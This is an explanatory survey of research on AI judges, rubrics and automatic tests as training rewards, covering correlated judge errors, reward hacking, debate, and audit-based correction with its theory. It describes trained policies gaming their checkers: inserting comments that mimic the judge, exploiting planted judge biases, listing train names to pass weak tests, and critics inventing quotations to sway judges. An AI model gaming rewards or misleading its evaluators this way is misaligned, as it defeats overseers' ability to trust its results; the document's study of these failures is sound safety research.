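An AI judge can catch a wrong answer only if it doesn't make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how often pairs of models give the same wrong answer. On one set of multiple-choice questions, answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, answered by 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

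Suppose a policy answers 100 questions wrongly, and a judge that works out its own answers is also wrong on 50 of them. If their wrong answers match 60% of the time, the judge approves 30 of the 100 errors. If their wrong answers matched only by chance, it would approve about 17.

Models shared more errors when they came from the same company, had the same architecture or were more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase, and that AI judges favour models similar to themselves. A better judge makes fewer mistakes, but the policy may share a larger proportion of them.

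The overlap is greatest when a model judges its own work. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked 12 models to predict whether programs would pass particular tests, then ran the tests. GPT-5 was the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct. Yet it was about 20 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed when judging its own programs as when judging an unrelated model's. Seven other judges also clearly favoured their own programs, with ratios between 1.2 and 6.

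This need not be favouritism, since a capable model probably corrects the faults it can recognise as it writes, so the faults left in its finished programs are mostly ones it can't. The effect also depends on the task. When the same judges checked whether texts followed simple instructions, such as avoiding commas, only two clearly preferred their own work.

Results are also mixed on whether judges favour models from their own family. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), judges ranked medical answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than other judges did. *BAITBENCH* (2026) used Claude and GPT judges to decide whether AI agents had taken planted shortcuts, and found no clear leniency towards either judge's own family.

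Using several judges from different companies can add little accuracy when the judges make the same errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. Under the same correction that applies to several rollouts from one prompt, the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with an expected number of less than one if their errors had been independent. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%.

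Kohli chose many items that people disagree on and counted the majority view of 100 people as correct, so some of these shared "errors" may be defensible readings. But the panel was also worth only 2.0 votes on a test of preferences between answers. Judges built differently may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one of the models built specifically for making decisions.

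### How training finds the judge's other mistakes

Even a judge whose mistakes differ from the policy's at the start of training can fail, because the policy learns to give wrong answers that the judge accepts. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics problems, using an AI judge's assessment of each solution as the reward. The judge received the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. The table shows results for the smallest policy (0.5 billion parameters) on 200 problems not used in training.

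| Judge | Solutions accepted, before → after | Solutions correct, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 60% → 91% | 33% → 11% |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

The Llama and OLMo judges were fooled even though they came from different model families than the policy. The larger Qwen judge, from the policy's own family, was fooled least. Across 12 combinations of judge and policy, a small sample, judges that were better at telling right from wrong solutions before training tended to be fooled less. Late in training, even the best judge accepted about half of all wrong solutions. One of the wrong solutions it accepted was correct in every step except the final addition.

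No combination improved accuracy by more than four percentage points, a gain that could be due to chance. When Wang rewarded true correctness instead, the larger policy, with 1.5 billion parameters, improved by 5.4 points, but the smaller one still showed no clear gain. The judge therefore explains the smaller policy's decline but not its failure to improve. These models are very small by current standards, and a strong judge may do better.

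The choice of judge also matters for agents that operate a computer. *SeekJudge* (2026) evaluated every rollout with both an AI judge, which supplied the reward, and a rule-based check. With one judge, the success rate rose during training by 30.1 percentage points according to the judge, but by only 5.1 according to the rule-based check. With another judge, the increases were 13.7 and 9.5 points, respectively.

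### When a rubric becomes the target

To study how much a grader's accuracy matters, Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and scientific questions, with rewards from either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Weak graders remain common, partly because strong ones cost much more to run. Every 25 training steps, they checked how many of the grader's newly credited criteria a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected.

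| Grader and subject | Newly credited criteria that the panel rejected |
|---|---|
| Weak, medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak, science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong, medicine | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Strong, science | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

Before training, the weak grader disagreed with the panel on only 17% of medical criteria. That figure covers all criteria, including easy ones, and is a poor guide to the credits a policy gains by training against the grader. On a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200, then lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The weak grader's reward kept rising, so it gave no sign that training should stop.

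The strong grader made about a seventh as many of these mistakes, but of the same kinds and in nearly the same proportions. In about 36% of them, the grader accepted an answer that met only some parts of a criterion. In another 35%, it credited something the answer never stated, and in the rest it accepted a related point in place of the required one.

Even with a perfect grader, the rubric's faults would remain. The panel compared medical answers from the model before and after training with the strong grader. With the rubrics, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but without them it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 points lower for factual correctness and 2.91 points lower for conciseness.

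Mahmoud and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. In a sample of their rubrics, about 90% of the weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% rewarded them for avoiding errors or unwanted content. It is easier to list what a good answer should include than every way it could go wrong. The evidence for this explanation is correlational, and the panel's judgement may be biased, for instance in how it weighs length.

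In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a judge has a known bias. They added a bonus of 0.5 to an ordinary AI judge's score whenever an output had a certain irrelevant feature. The features were particular words, a blessing, praise for the answer itself and a rigid format. They tested each feature on two kinds of task, following instructions and answering health questions.

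The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight settings. In the health task with a bonus for self-praise, its score on a medical test fell from 42.8 before training to 36.1, whereas training without any bonus raised it to 47.4. Exploitation began between steps 68 and 478. It started sooner when good answers already tended to contain the rewarded feature, because training on quality then also made the feature more common. In the two settings without exploitation, the researchers suspect the feature was too rare for the policy to come across it in the time available.

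A short training run can therefore look safe because the policy hasn't yet learned to exploit the weakness. An AI agent that compared outputs from different stages of training detected the problem in all six cases, while AI monitors that examined one stage at a time missed it in three. However, the researchers planted a single bias in each run, whereas real judges have many at once.

### Tests that accept wrong answers

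Automatic tests avoid the biases of an AI judge, but they can check the wrong thing. In Helff and colleagues' problems, a model reads descriptions of trains and must state a general rule for which ones go east, such as "trains with a red car". A simple test checks only whether the answer gives the right direction for each train shown. A model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name, without finding a rule. A stricter test renames the trains and checks the same answer again, so a real rule still passes but a list of names fails.

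The researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps, one using the simple test as its reward and the other using the strict test. In the simple-test run, scores on both tests rose together until about step 250. After that, only the simple test's score kept rising, and by the end it was about 3.5 points above the strict test's score on a 10-point scale. In the strict-test run, the gap between the two scores stayed near zero. The runs differed only in the test used as the reward, which is good evidence that the simple test caused the gap.

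Some released models took the same shortcut. GPT-5 nano took it on 368 of 1,000 problems, and the much stronger GPT-5 on only four. GPT-5 mini never took it when set to reason briefly, but took it more than 80 times when set to reason at length. Models trained without automatic tests, such as GPT-4o, never took it. This comparison is weaker evidence, because the researchers had to guess how OpenAI trained its models, and two of the three Olmo models trained on automatic tests didn't take the shortcut either. All the problems came from one kind of logic puzzle.

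Researchers disagree about how much harm such errors do. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes one account in which training withstands test error rates of up to 20% and another in which training amplifies the errors. Differences in the kind of error may explain part of the disagreement. If a test accepts every wrong answer 20% of the time, a correct answer still earns five times as much reward on average. But if the test always accepts one kind of wrong answer, that kind earns as much reward as a correct answer and may be easier to produce.

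Developers can look for such gaps before training starts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes fuzzing the tests, which means running them on many automatically generated inputs to see which incorrect inputs pass.

### Tests that reject correct work

Making tests stricter can cause the opposite problem. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming tasks, and AI companies routinely reported new models' scores on it. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* announced that the company had stopped using it. OpenAI had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and OpenAI found that 59.4% of the audited tasks had serious faults in the tests or the task description.

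That is about 82 tasks, or at least 16% of the full set, since nobody re-examined the other 362. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required specific details that a correct solution didn't need. For one task, they required a function name that didn't appear in the description, so correct programs that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

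Reviewers had missed these faults when OpenAI created the set in 2024. Three experts examined each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept only those that seemed sound. Many of the remaining faults became noticeable only once models could solve most of the other tasks.

SWE-bench Verified measures finished models, but similar tests used in training would penalise correct work. If every attempt at a task fails, a method that compares attempts gets no training signal from that task. If one attempt passes because it happens to use the name the tests require, training rewards a lucky guess. Training can also reward memory. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them the model recalled the required detail from the software's release notes.

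### Debate as a defence

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) most directly addresses the problem of a judge weaker than the model it trains. A Gemini 2.5 Flash model solved competition-style mathematics problems, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite acted as the judge. In ordinary training, the judge read each solution and decided whether the final answer was correct. In debate training, the Flash model also played a critic that argued against the solution before the judge decided. If the judge voted for the solution six times out of eight, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

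The researchers never gave the judge the right answers. They used those answers only to measure progress and to directly train a comparison model.

| Training | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 72.6% |
| AI judge with debate | 74.7% |
| Right answers as the reward | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed 45% of the gap between the judge and the right answers, or only two percentage points. More importantly, debate kept accuracy close to its peak as training continued. With the judge alone, accuracy fell after the peak while rewards kept rising, and the policy learned to insert comments made to look like the judge's own. Avoiding this decline is valuable because a developer without the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

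The success depended on restraining the critic. In early experiments without a word limit, it wrote ever longer critiques and won almost every debate because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but leave little room to explain a subtle mistake. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic often invented quotations and errors and easily swayed the judge. Letting the solver reply restored accuracy almost to the level of debate with the normal judge.

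Kenton and colleagues cite a study by Wells and colleagues, also from 2026, in which debate improved accuracy but critics exploited the judge and reward hacking got worse. They think the two studies' results may differ because Wells and colleagues used easier problems and an artificially weakened policy. In Kenton and colleagues' own experiments, reward hacking developed faster when the judge compared two solutions than when it saw only one. AI preference labels also rely on comparisons, so they may have the same problem.

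Mathematics gives a critic definite errors to point out, but it is also unclear whether debate would work where nobody can check the answer, as in open-ended research or questions of value. The solver and critic were the same model, so the critic could miss a mistake that both make. Debate training was slower because the researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable, and because only half of each batch trained the solver.

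### What people still have to check

With these substitutes, people write the principles, rubrics and tests instead of judging most outputs themselves, and they check a sample of the results to find out how often the substitutes are wrong. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring a judge's errors against known answers for each model it grades, because a judge that is accurate on one model's work may score another's too high.

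A poor sample can make a judge look much better than it is. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), researchers adjusted a judge's instructions until it matched human labels 80% of the time on a set of 15 software projects. With the same instructions, the judge matched human labels only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54. A judge needs to be tested on outputs that weren't used to adjust it, and tested again as training changes the policy.

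AI judges can reduce the number of human checks an audit needs. But Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no statistical correction can cut that number by more than half. An audit that needs 3,000 human checks without a judge would still need at least 1,500 with such a judge, which would cost at least $30,000 at $20 per check.

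Sending people only the cases on which AI judges disagree would be cheaper, but it would miss the errors the judges share. In Kohli's test, all nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on about 29 of them.

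## Why a training record cannot reveal its own checker's mistakes

When Kohli's nine AI judges all agreed, only human labels showed which verdicts were wrong. A developer who trains a policy against an automatic checker has the same problem, because the checker's acceptance doesn't show whether an answer is correct. In September 2026, Moya and colleagues proved that no analysis of the training log can solve this problem without outside information about which answers are correct.

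### Two worlds with the same log

Suppose a checker accepts 100 of a policy's answers during training, all of them programs that pass every available test. Forty of the programs fail on empty lists, which the tests never try. All 100 are correct if the task doesn't require programs to handle empty lists, but 40 are accepted errors if it does.

The training logs in the two worlds are identical. Both runs start from the same policy, so with the same random choices they draw the same first prompt and produce the same answer. The checker gives that answer the same reward in both runs, because its rule doesn't depend on what the developer wanted. The algorithm then makes the same update, so both runs begin the second step with the same policy. The same reasoning applies to every later step, so the logs never diverge.

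The argument rests on a few premises:

- The checker, the pool of prompts and the definition of a correct answer stay fixed during training.
- The checker accepts every correct answer, so its only mistakes are accepted errors.
- Training and monitoring use no information about correctness except the checker's verdicts.

These limits apply even if the log holds every prompt, answer and verdict, the policy's parameters and probabilities at each step, and anything a program can calculate from these. Asking the same checker more questions doesn't remove them either. The second premise simplifies the mathematics, but the limits don't depend on it, because even more worlds fit the same log if the checker can also reject correct answers.

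### Detecting, identifying and reducing accepted errors

The first result concerns detection by a monitor, which here means any program that reads the log and raises an alarm to report accepted errors. Since the logs match, the monitor is equally likely to raise an alarm in both worlds. If it does so in 30% of runs when 40 answers are wrong, it also does so in 30% of runs when none are.

Knowing that some answers are wrong isn't enough to identify them. Suppose answers 1 to 60 are correct and 61 to 100 are wrong in one world, and the reverse is true in another. Both worlds contain errors and produce the same log. A monitor that marks answer 75 as wrong is right in the first world and mistaken in the second. Its probabilities of error in the two worlds add up to 1, so in at least one of them it does no better than a coin toss.

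Moya and colleagues define selective control as training that lowers the probability of accepted errors without lowering the probability of correct answers. It does not require identifying each error, but developers still cannot guarantee it, because no update achieves it in both mirrored worlds. For example, an update that makes answers 61 to 100 rarer and leaves the others alone is ideal in the first world, but in the second it makes correct answers rarer and keeps every error.

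Common safeguards have the same limit if they use only the policy, a reference model and the checker's rewards. The penalty for drifting from the starting model restricts how far the error rate can move, but not in which direction. If the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting model is at most 0.02, the probability of accepted errors can't rise or fall by more than 10 percentage points. A similar penalty, which keeps the relative probability of two accepted answers near its starting value, can even undo progress by pulling the policy back after it has come to favour the correct answer.

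Moya and colleagues show this in a small simulation of two mirrored worlds, using a penalty on how sharply the reward responds to small changes in the policy. Without the penalty, training achieved selective control at every recorded moment in one world and at none in the other. With the strongest penalty, it never achieved selective control in the first world and did so less than a quarter of the time in the second. Tuning the penalty changed which world benefited, and the log could not be used to tell which world was the real one.

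### Knowledge that escapes the result

These limits apply to guarantees that must hold in every world compatible with the checker. A monitor can still work well on a particular task if someone knows enough about the task to exclude some of those worlds. In Helff and colleagues' train puzzles, for instance, models listed the eastbound trains by name when they should have stated a general rule. Anyone who knows that a list of names isn't a rule can find these answers in the log, but the log doesn't supply that knowledge.

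The premise of no outside information therefore excludes human labels, hidden tests, reference solutions that the checker doesn't use, another model's opinion, and any assumption about what wrong answers tend to look like. Most developers have some of these, so monitoring can still be useful. Its success depends on the accuracy of the outside information added to the log, and a larger log can't establish that accuracy.

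### Why a second source must make different mistakes

An earlier paper, *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), uses a similar pair of worlds. It describes a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and shows the maximum reward. From its observations alone, the robot cannot tell whether the false reward is the one for showering or the one for baking cakes. If nothing limits how rewards can be false, then for every world there is another with the same observed rewards but reversed true rewards, so the worst-case loss of any learning method is at least half that of the worst possible method.

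A learner can do badly even if it knows that false rewards are rare. In one construction, at most two of ten risky situations have false rewards, but a learner that treats the rewards only as evidence can still lose 0.9 per step in the long run, where the maximum reward is 1. The learner finds out each situation's reward only by being in that situation, so nothing ever contradicts a false high reward.

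Everitt and colleagues prove that the learner can recover the true rewards if it can also observe each situation from elsewhere, through either one source known to be reliable or enough sources for a majority vote. If at most three sources are wrong, seven are enough, because at least four of them are right. The occasional thorough evaluations that Amodei and colleagues proposed in 2016 are one way to get these outside observations. But the vote works only if there is a known limit on how many sources are wrong together. A vote among Kohli's nine judges could not have corrected the items that all nine got wrong.

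Statisticians have a method for estimating raters' error rates without any known answers, which *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) traces back to Dawid and Skene in 1979. Suppose three judges are each better than chance, make independent mistakes, and are equally accurate on correct and wrong answers. If the first two agree 74% of the time, the first and third 66%, and the second and third 62%, the first judge's accuracy $a_1$ follows from

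$$(2a_1 - 1)^2 = \frac{(2 \times 0.74 - 1)(2 \times 0.66 - 1)}{2 \times 0.62 - 1} = 0.64$$

which gives 90%. The others come out at 80% and 70%. Two judges would supply only one agreement rate, too little to work out two accuracies. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) cites an earlier result that this kind of inference needs at least three informative labels per item.

The calculation fails when judges share mistakes. Three judges that always make the same mistakes agree 100% of the time, and the formula then gives each of them an accuracy of 100%. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* drops the assumption of independence for language models, because they share training text, benchmarks, synthetic data and alignment methods. Without that assumption, the judges' answers can at best narrow their error rates to a range. On the items that all nine of Kohli's judges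 got wrong, about half of the errors came from calling two sentences contradictory when they weren't.

### When the share of accepted errors grows

Training can shift the balance between correct answers and accepted errors in either direction, even when the checker rewards both equally. In the simplest case, a prompt has one correct answer, one accepted error and one rejected answer, and training adjusts a separate score for each. Training reinforces both accepted answers, but it reinforces the more frequent one more. If the policy gives the accepted error more often than the correct answer, the error's share of accepted answers therefore grows.

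Let $p$ be the probability that the checker accepts an answer and $q$ the share of accepted answers that are wrong, so correct answers have probability $p(1-q)$. With a dot for the rate of change, correctness falls while reward rises whenever

$$p\,\dot{q} > (1-q)\,\dot{p}$$

Suppose the checker accepts two thirds of answers and 30% of these are wrong. If acceptance rises by one percentage point, correctness rises by 0.7 points. But if the share of accepted answers that are wrong also rises by two points, this lowers correctness by about 1.3 points, which outweighs the gain. The policy then gets worse while its reward improves.

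In a neural network, all answers share the same parameters, so reinforcing one kind of answer also affects the others. Let $\bar{s}_G$, $\bar{s}_H$ and $\bar{s}_N$ be the directions of parameter change that most increase the log-probability of correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers. Moya and colleagues prove that the share of accepted errors grows exactly when

$$(\bar{s}_H - \bar{s}_G)^{\top}(\bar{s}_G - \bar{s}_N) \;+\; q\,\lVert \bar{s}_H - \bar{s}_G \rVert^2 > 0$$

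The first term, which they call leakage, measures whether learning to prefer correct answers to rejected ones also teaches the policy to prefer accepted errors to correct answers. Suppose rejected answers tend to be short, correct ones longer and accepted errors longer still. A policy that learns to write longer answers then also learns to prefer the errors to correct answers, so leakage is positive. If accepted errors are instead shorter than correct answers, learning to write longer answers makes the policy favour correct answers over the errors, and leakage is negative.

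The second term is never negative. It reflects how accepted errors contribute to the reward in proportion to their share. The push towards more errors grows with that share, unless training also changes the directions in the formula.

In a simulation with exact updates, Moya and colleagues varied the starting share of accepted errors. Initial acceptance was two thirds in every case.

| Starting share of accepted errors | First term at the start | Second term at the start | Correctness as acceptance rose |
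|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1 | 0.4 | Rose throughout |
| 30% | −1 | 1.2 | Rose, then fell |
| 50% | −1 | 2.0 | Fell throughout |

With these settings, the share begins to grow if it starts above 25%. At 30% it grew from the start, but rising acceptance outweighed this growth for a while. When the researchers changed only the rejected answers, so that the first term started at −3, correctness rose throughout, even with a starting share of 30%. A developer can't calculate either term from the log, because both require knowing which accepted answers are wrong.

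In practice, the share of accepted errors does not always grow during training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* trained small coding models with the roughly three tests per task that come with a public set of Python problems, and compared them with models trained on about 105 extra tests per task. The share did not grow over 400 steps, or in a run twice as long. On tasks not used in training, the two groups finished within 0.2 percentage points of each other. The untrained models already wrote the same wrong programs, so training seems to have kept existing errors rather than taught new ones. The researchers needed the extra tests to see any of this. The tasks were short and the models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, so longer training of stronger models may turn out differently.

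The effect of a checker's mistakes depends largely on whether a policy can learn to produce the errors the checker accepts. *Checking the Checkers* describes arithmetic experiments in which a checker wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python". Accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound checker. When a checker's trigger worked only half the time, the policy didn't exploit it.

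Purely random mistakes do less damage. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that training with such mistakes succeeds as long as the checker accepts a larger share of correct answers than of wrong ones. A checker that accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones has a margin of 70 points, so its mistakes mainly slow learning.

### What audits add

Each audit rules out every world in which the audited answer has the opposite label to the one the audit found. If the two mirrored worlds were the only possibilities, a single audit of answer 75 would show which one is real. Otherwise, it would settle only the label of answer 75.

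The simplest way to use audits is to push the policy away from the accepted errors they find. Because answers share parameters, this can make correct answers rarer too. Moya and colleagues therefore remove the part of the push that would change the acceptance rate. With this projected correction, the policy's parameters $\theta$ change at the rate

$$\dot{\theta} = g_R - \lambda\, P_{\perp} \nabla p_{H_A}$$

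Here $g_R$ is the direction that raises the reward fastest, $\nabla p_{H_A}$ is the direction that raises the probability of audited errors fastest, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. $P_{\perp}$ removes the component parallel to $g_R$, so at any given moment the correction doesn't change how fast acceptance grows. Every accepted answer is either correct or an accepted error, so any probability the correction removes from accepted errors goes to accepted correct answers. If the checker also rejects correct answers, as many of the SWE-bench Verified tests did, overall correctness could fall even as accepted errors become rarer.

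The main theorem bounds the share of accepted errors at time $t$:

$$q(t) \le q_\infty + \bigl(q(0) - q_\infty\bigr)\, e^{-\lambda\kappa t}, \qquad q_\infty = \frac{D}{4\lambda\kappa}$$

Over time, the bound approaches $q_\infty$. $D$ is an upper limit on how strongly the checker's reward pushes towards errors, and $\kappa$ measures how effective the correction remains. With a starting share of 40%, $\lambda\kappa = 1$ and $D = 0.2$, the bound is 6.7% at $t = 3$ and approaches 5%. Doubling $\lambda$ halves this limit to 2.5%. Errors may persist because the reward keeps reinforcing them while the correction pushes against them.

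The theorem assumes that audits cover every accepted error the policy produces throughout the training period, but sparse audits cover far fewer. The theorem also assumes perfectly accurate audits, exact updates in continuous time, and a correction that never becomes too weak.

Fewer audits can be enough if training the policy against the audited errors also makes the others less likely. People can audit accepted answers at random and weight each error they find by the inverse of its chance of being selected. On average, this gives the same correction as auditing every accepted answer. But if a batch has 1,000 accepted answers, 40 of them wrong, and people audit 1%, there is a 67% chance that they find no errors and the batch produces no correction. Any error they do find counts 100 times, so one unusual error could dominate the update. The averaging argument also doesn't cover accepted answers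 that have no chance of being selected. In the simulations, auditing small fixed sets of answers left many errors in place.

A checker, like an AI judge, needs retesting as the policy changes. *Checking the Checkers* cites a checker that worked without reference answers and rejected 68% of wrong answers from weaker models but only 17% of those from stronger ones. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) adds that a judge's error rate can depend on the sequence of agent actions it reads. The paper recommends auditing a random sample with known selection probabilities, and reporting a range where earlier measurements don't cover the new agent.

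### The language model experiment

Moya and colleagues tested the correction on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model. Each prompt gave six digits and a rule for replacing each digit with two others, so a correct answer had 12 digits. The checker looked only at the last two. Every prompt also contained a hint with the right last two digits and a wrong beginning, so a model that copied the hint gave a wrong answer that the checker accepted.

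The model first learned from demonstrations of correct answers, copied hints and rejected answers. It then went through 20 rounds of reinforcement learning with 16 answers per round, 320 in total. The table gives averages over five runs, measured on prompts not used in training.

| Training | Accepted | Correct | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
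| No audits | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| All accepted answers audited | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Half audited | 99.1% | 93.9% | 5.2% |
| A quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |

Someone who saw only the acceptance rates would judge all four trained models to be almost equally good. Auditing a quarter of accepted answers kept 97% of the improvement in correctness and took 72 audits per run on average, compared with about 293 for full auditing. Auditing half did slightly worse than auditing a quarter, but results varied by several points between runs, so the difference is probably due to chance.

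The audits mattered more than the projection. At each level of auditing, a plain correction without the projection finished between 0.9 and 3.3 points higher. The projection helped earlier on. With full auditing, correctness on a separate set of prompts after five rounds was 85.0% with the projection and 65.6% without it. The two methods also audited different numbers of answers, so this comparison doesn't match them on the amount of auditing.

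### Why this task may flatter partial audits

The task was built around one kind of accepted error, copying the hint, so each audit that found a copied hint helped the policy avoid the same mistake on other prompts. If there were instead 100 equally common kinds of accepted error and the audits found 30 errors during the run, about 74 kinds would never appear among them. The correction would reduce those kinds only if avoiding the ones it had found also made the others rarer.

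The model could also fall back on a method it knew when the correction discouraged copying, because it had already learned from correct demonstrations and solved 30.5% of the problems before reinforcement learning began. On a problem the model can't solve, discouraging one error that the checker accepts might only lead the model to another.

A program supplied the audit results and made no mistakes. If human auditors missed a random half of the errors, the average correction would be half as strong but point in the same direction, and a larger $\lambda$ could compensate. If they never recognised one kind of error, the correction would not target that kind at any value of $\lambda$.

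These audits were also not sparse by the standards of human review. The 72 audits covered 22.5% of everything the policy produced. In the small training run of 10,240 rollouts, auditing a quarter of accepted answers could take up to 2,560 audits, which would cost about $51,000 at $20 each. The experiment didn't test coverage of 1%, and Moya and colleagues leave correction from limited and imperfect audits to future work.

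### Feedback that is biased on a fraction of cases

Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, uses two worlds to study human preference labels that are unreliable on only some prompts. The worlds have opposite true preferences on these hard prompts, which make up a fraction $\alpha$ of the total, and the same preferences on all others. A learner sees $n$ randomly drawn prompts and can request a label for each, which marks either answer A or answer B as preferred. In the proofs, labels on hard prompts favour A with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon$ in one world and $\tfrac{1}{2} - \varepsilon$ in the other. Labels on all other prompts are equally likely to favour A or B.

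Let $\gamma$ be the average value lost by following the wrong world's preferences. Whatever method the learner uses, its expected loss in the worse of the two worlds is at least

$$\frac{\gamma}{4}\, e^{-n \alpha \kappa(\varepsilon)}, \qquad \kappa(\varepsilon) = 4\varepsilon\, \operatorname{artanh}(2\varepsilon)$$

This $\kappa$ is the information in one label on a hard prompt, and is unrelated to the $\kappa$ in the audit theorem. Suppose 1% of prompts are hard and labels on them split 60 to 40. After 1,000 prompts, the learner has seen about ten hard ones, and the bound is 11% of $\gamma$. The bound falls to 1% of $\gamma$ after about 4,000 prompts, and is below 0.01% after 10,000. More labels of the same kind therefore help here, although slowly when hard prompts are rare.

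Knowing which prompts are hard makes the labels go much further. With a reliable flag for hard prompts, the learner can label only those and follow the majority. To keep the expected loss below $\eta$, it needs to draw on average

$$Q = \frac{1}{2\alpha\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{\gamma}{\eta}$$

prompts. With the same figures and a target loss of 1% of $\gamma$, it draws about 23,000 prompts but labels only about 230. Without the flag, the same majority test would have to include all the coin tosses, and would need about 2.3 million labels for the same assurance. A flag that recognises only half of the hard prompts doubles the number of prompts to draw. Gaikwad suggests building such flags from disagreements between models or from a small set of audits, and outlines simulations to test the idea, but reports no results.

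The proofs don't quite match the bias that the paper describes. Gaikwad states that labels favour the truly better answer with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon$ in one world and $\tfrac{1}{2} - \varepsilon$ in the other, but the better answer also switches between the worlds. Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and A is better in the first world, so A gets 60% of the labels there. In the second world B is better but gets only 40%, so A gets 60% again, and no number of labels is enough to tell the worlds apart. The proofs need labels that differ between the worlds, and in that version the majority always favours the better answer. The bound therefore applies to feedback that is weak but right on average, and doesn't cover misleading feedback.

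The two papers' limits differ for this reason:

| | Fixed checker (Moya and colleagues' setting) | Partly informative labels (the setting of Gaikwad's proofs) |
|---|---|---|
| Where feedback may fail | Any accepted answer | A fixed share of prompts |
| Feedback in the two worlds | Identical | Different on hard prompts |
| Effect of more feedback of the same kind | None | The minimum loss shrinks exponentially |
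| What helps | Outside information about correct answers | More labels, or a flag for hard prompts |

A developer who sees labels split 60 to 40 on hard prompts can't tell from the split whether the labels weakly favour the better answer or reflect a shared mistake. In Gaikwad's example, one reliable audit of a hard prompt would show which, because the better answer to every such prompt differs between the two cases.

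## Choosing which outputs to audit and how to penalise errors

A developer who can audit only some outputs has to decide which ones to check and how to change the reward when an audit finds an error. Some common training methods limit how much a larger penalty can make up for fewer audits, which makes the choice of outputs more important.

### The arithmetic of deterrence

In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker treated crime as a choice in which offenders weigh the gain against the chance and severity of punishment. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) apply the same reasoning to training in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*. Here, a model has an "incentive" to do something if training makes that behaviour more likely, even if the model doesn't calculate anything.

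Let $\Omega$ be the extra reward that a persuasive wrong answer earns, and $p$ the probability of an audit. An answer that fails the audit earns $r_M$, and any other answer earns $r_A$. If audits are always right, training discourages the error when

$$p\,(r_A - r_M) > \Omega$$

With a gain of 1 and 5% of outputs audited, the gap between the two rewards must exceed 20. If reviewers catch only 30% of the errors they check, the chance of an error being penalised falls to 1.5% and the gap must exceed about 67. If they also reject 10% of correct answers, only the 20-point difference between the two rejection rates deters errors, so the gap must exceed 100. If reviewers reject correct and wrong answers equally often, no gap is large enough.

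These figures assume that the policy keeps the gain even when an audit catches the error. *ReplayAudit* (2026), which is about auditing companies that fine-tune models for clients, assumes that a cheat who is caught loses the gain. It calculates that with 10 random checks among 200 items, the loss from being caught must exceed 19 times the gain to deter a single deviation, but only 1.45 times the gain to deter ten. This is because ten deviations have a 41% chance of exposure, and a cheat caught once loses the gain from all ten. Reinforcement learning usually penalises only the rollout that failed its audit, so further errors don't increase a policy's risk of losing all its gains.

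A single audit rate also discourages some errors but not others. With 5% audits and a gap of 20, training discourages an error that gains 0.5 but not one that gains 3, which would need a gap of 60. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) studies a similar case, in which people differ in how much they lose when caught. It proves that auditing until nobody cheats is optimal only if audits cost nothing. A developer's audit rate may therefore still be right even if some errors remain.

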